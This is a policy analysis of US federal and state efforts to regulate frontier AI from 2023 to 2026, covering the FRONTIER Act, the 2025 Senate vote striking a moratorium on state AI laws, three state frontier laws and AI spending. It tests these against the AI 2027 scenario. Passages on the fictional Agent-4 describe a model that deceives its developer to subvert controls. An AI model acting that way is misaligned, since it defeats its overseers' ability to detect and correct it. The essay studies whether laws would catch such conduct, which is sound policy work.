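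On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte and Trahan, asked House leaders to act immediately. Their letter, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Those bills were waiting for leaders to schedule a vote, but the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, and lists no further action as of September. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), published the same day as the letter, reported that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

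### The Senate draft, September 2026

The Senate talks involved more powerful people. Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar. Reuters described their draft, citing unnamed sources, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the Reuters report.

The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The rules would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a broader duty of care in her *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Her office describes that duty as covering any foreseeable harm to an AI platform's users.

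The three negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had canceled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and the senators had published no text.

This failure is the hardest one to blame on indifferent leaders. Thune decides what reaches the Senate floor and Cruz decides what his committee takes up, so a bill they both supported could easily have gotten a hearing or a vote. They and Klobuchar either disagreed about its contents or ran out of time before the election.

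### New drafts, October to December 2026

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own plan on October 7. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) lists mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers among the plan's principles. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. With Democrats about to take over the Senate, Cantwell is in line to chair the committee that has handled most of these bills.

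On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the bill a floor that states can build on, and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

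By December 4 the outline had become a discussion draft, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that these two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

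Hashim and colleagues consider this last point a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The election probably explains much of it. Before November, sponsors needed votes from a Republican majority that wanted preemption, and afterward they could write for a Democratic majority. Maloy's support suggests that some Republicans will accept a bill without preemption. Obernolte's support is less certain, since Trahan presented the revision as her own bill. Without him, the FRONTIER Act may lose Republican votes it needs to survive a filibuster or a veto.

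### The designs compared

| Proposal | Models or companies covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Strongest sanction | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models; high-risk uses | License, testing, incident reports | New independent body | Loss of license | Outline |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations, general-purpose or in certain fields | Notice, security, license before release | Undecided | Refusal of license | Outline |
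| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Frontier models | Review before release | Commerce | Review before release | Introduced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing before release | Energy | No release without testing; at least $1 million a day | In committee |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, audits | Commerce; state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
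| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports, framework, audits, verifier | Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | Temporary shutdown; up to $10 million a day | In committee |
| Homeland Security bill, July 2026 | Systems capable of "catastrophic harm" | Obey shutdown orders | Homeland Security | Shutdown | Introduced |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Most advanced models | Duty of care | Undecided | Blocked release | Private talks |
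| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Advanced models | Evaluations | Commerce | Blocked model | Summary |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Frontier models | Framework, incident reports, outside checks | Commerce | Emergency stop; civil penalties | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | Approval before release | Commerce | Refusal of approval | Introduced |

Despite the number of proposals, the main ideas have changed relatively little. Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page proposal already included licenses, audits and incident reports. Later sponsors worked out details such as which companies the rules would cover, which incidents would count, who would do the audits and how a company could appeal.

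In 2023 and 2024, senators favored licensing, which keeps a company's model off the market until the government approves it. The sponsors of the June and July 2026 bills chose a less strict approach, an emergency power that lets a company release its model and keep selling it until the government objects. The MONITOR Act returns to licensing.

A law that requires a license only for release may not cover a company's most dangerous model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally and doesn't sell it, so such a law would never apply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is less strict in other ways, but its emergency orders would cover internal use.

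### Regulators, committees and companies

Sponsors have proposed at least four kinds of regulator for frontier AI, and each has a drawback. The Energy Department runs laboratories that test nuclear weapons and can handle secrets, but it doesn't normally regulate software companies. Commerce already has a center for evaluating AI, which the June draft would have written into law, but the department usually promotes American business. Homeland Security deals with cyberattacks on infrastructure. A new agency would take time to build. The recent House bills would all give the job to Commerce, so the dispute over who should regulate may be nearly over.

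The choice of regulator also affects which committees handle a bill. The June draft covered frontier AI, job training and sharing cyber threat information, so several committees could have claimed parts of it. Obernolte and Trahan reduced the number to two by introducing the frontier rules alone, but the chair of either can still delay the bill.

Defenders of preemption argue that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded to Cantwell's plan by calling a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored both Obernolte–Trahan proposals, said that 50 different laws could make the United States fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American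 AI Act*). This argument is strongest for rules on training a model, since a company can't easily train a separate version for each state. It is weaker for reporting rules, because a company can send similar reports to several governments.

AI companies have tried to shape federal AI law as well as resist it. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model. He also warned that passing it could end the pressure for a stronger law. If Hashim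 is right, Congress could pass a frontier AI law, contrary to the scenarios, and still leave a company like OpenBrain free to do as it likes.

### Would the FRONTIER Act have stopped Agent-4?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, would easily be in the top tier. It would have to report a model that deceives it to subvert controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's researchers suspect Agent-4 of something close to this.

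The Commerce Department would therefore get a report, and OpenBrain's verifier could see the evidence without waiting for a leak. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would hear about it within three days and could suspend internal use of Agent-4 for 45 days. At OpenBrain's pace by then, it could lose more than six years of algorithmic progress during a suspension.

But the Secretary, who works for a President who supports OpenBrain, wouldn't have to act and could find the evidence inconclusive, as half of the story's Oversight Committee does. The bill would do more to inform the executive branch than to give Congress a say. Incident reports would go to Commerce and state attorneys general, while each order would go to Congress, so Congress would learn of the danger through this law only if the Secretary issued an order.

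Fines might not deter OpenBrain either. The revenue that *AI 2027* forecast for the leading company by the end of 2025 works out to about $49 million a day. The ordinary fine of $1 million a day would be 2 percent of that, and the fine for defying an emergency order about 20 percent. The threat of prison for willful violations would probably matter more to executives.

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks and to license verifiers. For those rules to exist by October 1, 2027, the bill would also have to become law by early April, three months into the new Congress.

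### How close is a law?

The record so far supports *AI 2027*'s depiction of Congress. Members of both parties have proposed frontier AI bills for three years, but neither chamber has passed one. Neither Mythos nor the attack on Hugging Face changed this in 2026. Bipartisan sponsorship has not been a good sign that a bill will pass, because the failed proposals of 2023, 2024 and 2025 also had it.

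The opposing case rests on changes in 2026. Members now have detailed legal text for a problem that Blumenthal and Hawley could only outline. Obernolte and Trahan answered criticism with a revised bill in seven weeks, which suggests they wanted a law and not only publicity. The Senate majority leader joined the negotiations. The bills released since the election name the same regulator and leave stronger state laws in place, and earlier sponsors had disagreed on both points.

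The second case is good evidence that Congress could pass a law faster than before if enough members wanted to, but weaker evidence that they will. The new bills avoid the fight over preemption by giving up what many Republicans wanted from a federal law, and supporters still need Republican votes.

Commentators have mostly described the odds in words, so Binder's figure of about one major issue in four is a rough starting point. If a frontier law has a 25 percent chance of passing in 2027–28 and is equally likely to pass at any time in those two years, the chance that it passes by the end of October 2027 is about 10 percent. The chance may be lower because Congress passes many of its laws late in the term and the President opposes regulation. A major AI disaster could make it much higher.

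By this estimate, *AI 2027* has about a 90 percent chance of being right that no frontier AI law exists when the leak occurs. That outcome would do little to confirm its explanation that members of Congress are deferential and not kept informed.

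## The 2025 Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

U.S. states can regulate AI companies without a federal statute, and since 2025 three of them have passed laws for frontier developers. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Less than a day earlier, a shorter version had seemed to have enough votes to pass.

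### The House version

The idea of a moratorium seems to have come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Early in 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, later a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also wanted to preempt state laws, but warned in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

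The House did almost exactly that. On May 13, its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year bar on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Senator Cantwell's (2025) *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The bar would have covered both existing and new laws, and the committee offered no federal rules to replace them. Tech Policy Press reported that Republicans put it in a section of the budget bill on modernizing the government's computer systems. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they later exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, and the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

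The House vote is poor evidence of what members thought about state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, as Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. The bill passed by one vote, so her switch alone could have defeated it. Organized opposition grew only after the House voted, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

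### The link to broadband money

Senate Republicans planned to pass the budget bill by reconciliation, so the moratorium needed a real connection to the budget. On June 5, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, proposed text that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet service to places without it. The bill would add $500 million, and a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

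Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that a later draft would let the Commerce Department take back the whole $42.45 billion and attach the AI condition when it awarded the money again. Cruz said the condition applied only to new money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions qualify for reconciliation, surprised senators by approving the link between the AI condition and broadband money. Days later she reopened the question, and Cruz revised the text so that a state would risk its older grant only if it accepted some of the new money.

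The condition would have put the most pressure on poor, rural states. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. A rich state could turn down its share of $500 million and keep regulating AI. The Senate version was therefore less of a threat than the House version to the states most likely to regulate frontier AI.

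### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

By late June, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, along with groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) adds that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, had signed a letter against it.

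The most prominent Republican opponent in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she was trying to get the Kids Online Safety Act through Congress. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn hoped the deal would help the bill advance, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which credits Politico.

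A state law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, Morgan and Shepardson (2025) reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*. A law against AI voice cloning mainly burdens AI, so a company could have argued that it was not exempt. On the night of the deal, the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis that found the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day.

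### The final night

Two allies of the President, his former adviser Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis, also worked against the deal, spending June 30 attacking the moratorium as "AI amnesty" on Bannon's show. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. Her office denies that he persuaded her to leave the deal, and the legal analysis was a sufficient reason on its own, so it's hard to know how much the calls mattered.

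Blackburn announced at about 8 p.m. that she could not accept the compromise. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely, with Maria Cantwell as a cosponsor. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, then signed on. Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump would endorse the compromise publicly and bring Republicans back, but he stayed silent through the night.

The Senate voted after 4 a.m., during a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the Senate then passed the rest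 of the bill 51–50, and the President signed it on July 4.

### How many senators opposed the moratorium

The 99–1 result greatly overstates the agreement. Removing the moratorium took 51 votes, because an amendment fails on a tie. Assuming that all 47 members of the Democratic caucus would have voted together, reporting from that week gives this count:

| Point in the negotiations | Republicans publicly against it | Likely votes to strike |
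|---|---|---|
| Late June, before the deal | Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul | 50 |
| June 29, after the deal | Hawley, Paul | 49 |
| June 30, after Blackburn left the deal | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul | 50 |
| Later that night | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins | 51 |
| July 1, final vote | All except Tillis | 99 |

The early figures could be slightly low. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had voiced concerns without taking a position, and Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted four vocal Republican opponents from the start. Even so, about half the Senate supported the moratorium until the last evening. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report Cruz's claim that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He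 had an obvious interest in saying so, but judging by the count of 49, it probably would have passed, though not easily.

The other 48 Republicans had little to gain from defending a lost and unpopular provision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said afterwards that party leaders had wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite Republicans before they voted on the whole bill. Tillis's vote isn't clear evidence that he supported the moratorium either, because he opposed the budget bill itself and had just announced his retirement.

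The vote also shows little about frontier AI. Republican opponents talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Greene was a partial exception, saying she wouldn't vote for "the development of skynet", the machine intelligence that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed. Nobody can check that guess, but Blackburn did accept a deal that exempted laws protecting children and musicians but not laws on catastrophic risk.

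### Whether this was gridlock

The moratorium failed because a majority on the Senate floor turned against it, and neither the filibuster nor the veto played a part. The Senate settled the question only seven weeks after the House committee approved the provision. The episode was therefore not gridlock, even though many members of Congress wanted to change the law and it stayed the same.

Some of the largest technology companies lost when the Senate rejected the moratorium, although people who complain about gridlock on AI usually assume that inaction helps the companies. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and had the support of the White House's technology advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Because Congress declined to displace state law, the states stayed free to regulate, and the country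 ended up with more AI regulation and no new federal rules.

Blackburn cited Congress's own record to argue for this outcome. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, listing privacy and deepfake bills that Congress had failed to pass but states had passed in some form. Her reasoning supports the forecast that Congress won't pass a frontier AI law, but it contradicts the idea that nobody else will pass one.

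The coalition that defeated the moratorium was better suited to stopping a bill than to passing one. Bannon, labor unions, evangelicals and Senate Democrats needed 51 votes and one shared objection, while an ordinary bill needs 60 votes and supporters who agree on its text. Amba Kak, in comments the AI Now Institute reproduces, said it was easy to agree "on what we don't want" and harder to agree on what to do instead.

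### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought to add it to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, although neither chamber's version of the bill contained such a measure. Scalise had not published any text when MacKenzie described the attempt in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that opposed it. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Trump had a draft executive order on the subject ready, but congressional Republicans persuaded him to hold it back while they looked for a bill that could carry a moratorium.

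Negotiators released the text of the NDAA on December 7 without preemption of state AI laws, and the next morning Trump announced that he would sign an order creating "one rulebook", as Quinlan reported in *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of BEAD broadband funding that doesn't pay for building networks. This is a narrower version of the broadband condition the Senate had removed five months earlier.

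An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has passed no general AI statute for state laws to conflict with. The Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress (CSPC, 2025) reports that many legal experts noted the argument that only Congress can preempt state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made the same objection to each of the administration's later steps, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

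In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. As of November 29, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the commission's legal theory as something to watch for.

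The pressure may still have had some effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, because the legislature had amended the law before. The Colorado law also deals with consumer protection rather than frontier developers, and California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier developer laws.

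### Three state laws on frontier AI

Governors signed all three laws after the Senate vote. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; respect protections for whistleblowers |
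| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it within two weeks of Trump's order, despite the threat of a lawsuit.

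The House version of the moratorium would have made all three laws unenforceable until 2035. Under the last Senate version, the three states could have kept their laws by refusing the new broadband money, and New York's share, at least, was small. The 99–1 vote removed a threat to these laws, but they might have survived even if the moratorium had passed in that form.

The campaign for a moratorium may have helped supporters of state AI laws. In 2024, prominent national Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the fight had made it harder for national Democrats to speak against state AI rules, because doing so now meant siding with Cruz and Trump.

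### One national rule or many state ones

A company can offer the same AI model in every state, so it could in principle face 50 sets of rules. Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with them all. Legal costs take up a larger share of a startup's revenue than of Google's, which is why the industry's trade groups warned that startups would suffer most.

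Supporters of a national rule also make a democratic argument. If companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, California's legislature in effect regulates products for people in Ohio, who can't vote its members out. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that the Constitution leaves commerce between states to the federal government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that state laws could slow the development of military technology. Obsolete addresses the common worry about falling behind China by pointing out that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has still been catching up.

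The complaint about conflicting laws is weaker than it sounds. When Obsolete asked Chilson for AI laws that no company could obey at the same time, he cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but named no such laws. Differing definitions do cost money, but among the three frontier laws, a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

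The moratorium's main weakness was that it would have blocked state laws without replacing them. When Congress overrode state rules on food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, it replaced them with national rules. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that he might have accepted preemption if it came with a substantive federal standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", since states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

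Defenders of the moratorium replied that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. But companies have less reason to accept a federal law when the alternative is no law. By 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were offering companies relief from state rules as part of a bargain, and a moratorium would have given companies that relief with nothing required in return.

The best argument for federal rules on frontier AI is that states lack the classified information and laboratories to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which would endanger every state. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't require overriding the states, because federal testing could exist alongside state reporting rules.

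### The states in the scenarios

*AI 2027* came close to predicting the attempt. Its footnote on Congress lists preempting state laws among the favors the White House could do for OpenBrain in February 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario about six weeks before the House committee approved the moratorium. Trump himself tried to preempt state laws 14 months earlier than in the story. *AI 2027* did not predict that Republican governors would object or that Congress would reject preemption twice in one year.

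In AI 2027, no governor, state legislature or attorney general restrains OpenBrain. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, a national project makes the important decisions, which leaves the states with little to do. Both scenarios set most of the politics in Washington, so a reader could easily conclude that companies face no AI rules unless Congress passes them.

Unless a court or Congress intervenes, all three state laws will be in force by October 2027, when the leak occurs. A company like OpenBrain would already have published a safety framework. If Agent-4's behavior counted as a critical safety incident, OpenBrain would have to report it to New York within three days and to California within 15. At its September 2027 pace, OpenBrain would make about five months of algorithmic progress before the first deadline and two years before the second. Illinois's audits would start only in 2028, after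 the Oversight Committee had voted.

State officials could then learn of the danger from OpenBrain, without waiting for a whistleblower to go to *The New York Times*. They could fine OpenBrain for failing to report, but a company's duties to publish, report and undergo audits don't give officials the power to order it to stop using a model.

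## Emergency money for AI and for displaced workers

States can regulate AI companies, but they can't provide the federal money that appears in two of the scenarios. *Situational Awareness* describes trillions of dollars for a national AI project, and *AI 2027* describes payments for displaced workers.

Unemployment in *AI 2027* rises by one percentage point, or about 1.7 million people in a labor force of about 170 million. Relief payments of $600 a week to each of them for 26 weeks would cost about $27 billion. A $2 trillion project, the least that "trillions" can mean, would cost about 75 times as much.

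### Why money passes more easily than rules

Members of Congress can compromise more easily on spending than on rules. If one senator wants $10 billion for AI research and another wants none, they can agree on $5 billion, or put a new laboratory in the reluctant senator's state. A frontier AI law leaves less room for such deals. Its sponsors can adjust thresholds and fines, but they also have to decide whether it overrides state laws, and many members will vote against it if they dislike that decision.

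Spending also has deadlines that AI regulation lacks, because much of the government shuts down if Congress doesn't fund it. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the House cleared a stopgap bill to keep agencies open until December 11. Eight days before that money ran out, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving a single bill to carry another stopgap, the NDAA and other measures. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a possible trade in which Democrats would get a block on funding for offensive operations against Iran and the Pentagon would get new money for other needs, such as munitions.

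However, a deadline mostly protects existing programs. A stopgap usually continues the previous year's funding and bars agencies from starting anything new. Two months into fiscal 2027, Congress had still not settled the military's full-year budget, and a new AI project would have had to wait too.

Reconciliation bills cannot be filibustered. The July 2025 budget law passed the Senate 51–50 after senators struck the moratorium but left the AI spending intact. That spending included $450 million for AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding, $250 million for AI at Cyber Command and $150 million for the Energy Department to prepare scientific data for AI models. Few members outside the relevant committees had a reason to object to these sums, whereas the moratorium had opponents in every state.

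From January 2027, Democrats could use reconciliation to pass relief for workers without Republican votes, but the President could still veto it. Designating an appropriation as emergency spending would not protect it from a veto or a filibuster.

Senators who write the yearly spending bills are also wary of funding long projects with one-time money. The administration wanted nearly $69 billion of its fiscal 2027 defense request to be one-time mandatory spending, which reconciliation can provide. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* says senators moved that money into the regular budget to make funding more predictable. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, said that deterring adversaries was a bigger project than "one-time surges of cash" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A national AI project would need money for several years, so its supporters would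 probably face the same objection.

### Predicted sums and real ones

The four senators who had hosted the Insight Forums proposed the largest official spending target for AI. Their May 2024 roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created. In 2021 the commission had proposed doubling non-defense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

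The government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on such research when the roadmap came out, so the target meant about a tenfold increase. The senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft an emergency appropriation to close the gap. Congress never passed one, and fiscal 2026 ended in September.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body, went further, recommending above all that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence before China. The commission suggested multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies but named no total. Two years later Congress has not created the program. President Trump borrowed the comparison for his Genesis Mission order of November 2025, which directs the Energy Department's laboratories to use AI in science, according to *Aschenbrenner's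 Receipts*.

| Proposal or program | Amount | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Trillions by 2027–28 | No appropriation |
| Senate roadmap, 2024 | At least $32 billion a year, non-defense | No emergency appropriation |
| US–China commission, 2024 | Unspecified | No program |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | $39 billion for chip factories, $11 billion for research | Law |
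| July 2025 budget law, the three AI items above | $850 million | Law |
| Defense Autonomous Working Group, fiscal 2027 | $3 billion extra | Committee draft |
| Federal AI testing center, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Law |

Spending laws rarely list AI separately, so a full total would depend on which military and research programs one counted. Much of what Congress buys has little to do with frontier models. For example, the $3 billion in the draft defense bill, out of a budget of nearly $1.1 trillion, would pay for drones.

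The Commerce Department's testing center is the program closest to the worries in *AI 2027*. The department opened it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The roadmap's yearly target was 3,200 times the center's fiscal 2024 allotment. Most of the recent frontier AI bills would have Commerce evaluate or police advanced models. If Congress passed one without an appropriation, the department would have new duties and few people to carry them out.

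The CHIPS Act shows that Congress will subsidize a technology industry for national security, and that such a bill can get more than 60 votes in the Senate. But Congress authorized the chip subsidies in a defense bill that became law in January 2021 and did not provide the money until August 2022, 19 months later. On the same schedule, a national AI project authorized in January 2027 would get its first money in August 2028. The project would also need at least 40 times as much money.

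### What a national project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could achieve with enough money and political support. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of the economy, a share equal to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget during the Apollo program peaked at 0.8 percent, equal to about $244 billion.

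Their main calculation assumes three years of spending at the Apollo rate:

1. The project spends 80 percent of the money on hardware, and each year's chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar than the last.
2. It uses all of the chips together for one 100-day training run, at 40 percent of their maximum speed.
3. The run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected from existing trends that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. From the two results, they settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 2,000 times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

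The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the project could get this from gas plants that companies already planned to open in 2027, with the Defense Production Act giving its orders priority. They were less sure about the timing, because researchers have to run smaller experiments before a very large one, and more money doesn't always speed those up.

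Aschenbrenner's project would cost $2 trillion over four years, or $500 billion a year, twice the Apollo rate. The cheaper project that Berg and Ho describe would still cost $244 billion a year, nearly 8 times the roadmap's $32 billion target. Since Congress did not meet that target, it is unlikely to fund either project without a much greater sense of emergency.

### Whether private money removed the need

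The $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's estimate is close to what they projected American companies would spend on AI hardware anyway. Based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, they expected that spending to average about $230 billion a year in the United States. Much of the project's advantage would therefore come from combining computers that rival companies would otherwise use separately. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

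Private plans have already reached the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate as a $500 billion investment over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak in today's terms. The investors may not spend all they announced, but members of Congress have little reason to borrow trillions for data centers that investors are offering to build.

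Senators have recently been more interested in what the industry should pay. On November 19, 2026, the Senate voted 62–33 for an energy permitting bill that would make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, and only two Republicans voted against. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission lines over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. A bill that charges AI companies can evidently get 60 votes, at least when voters are angry about electricity prices and the bill also makes it easier to build.

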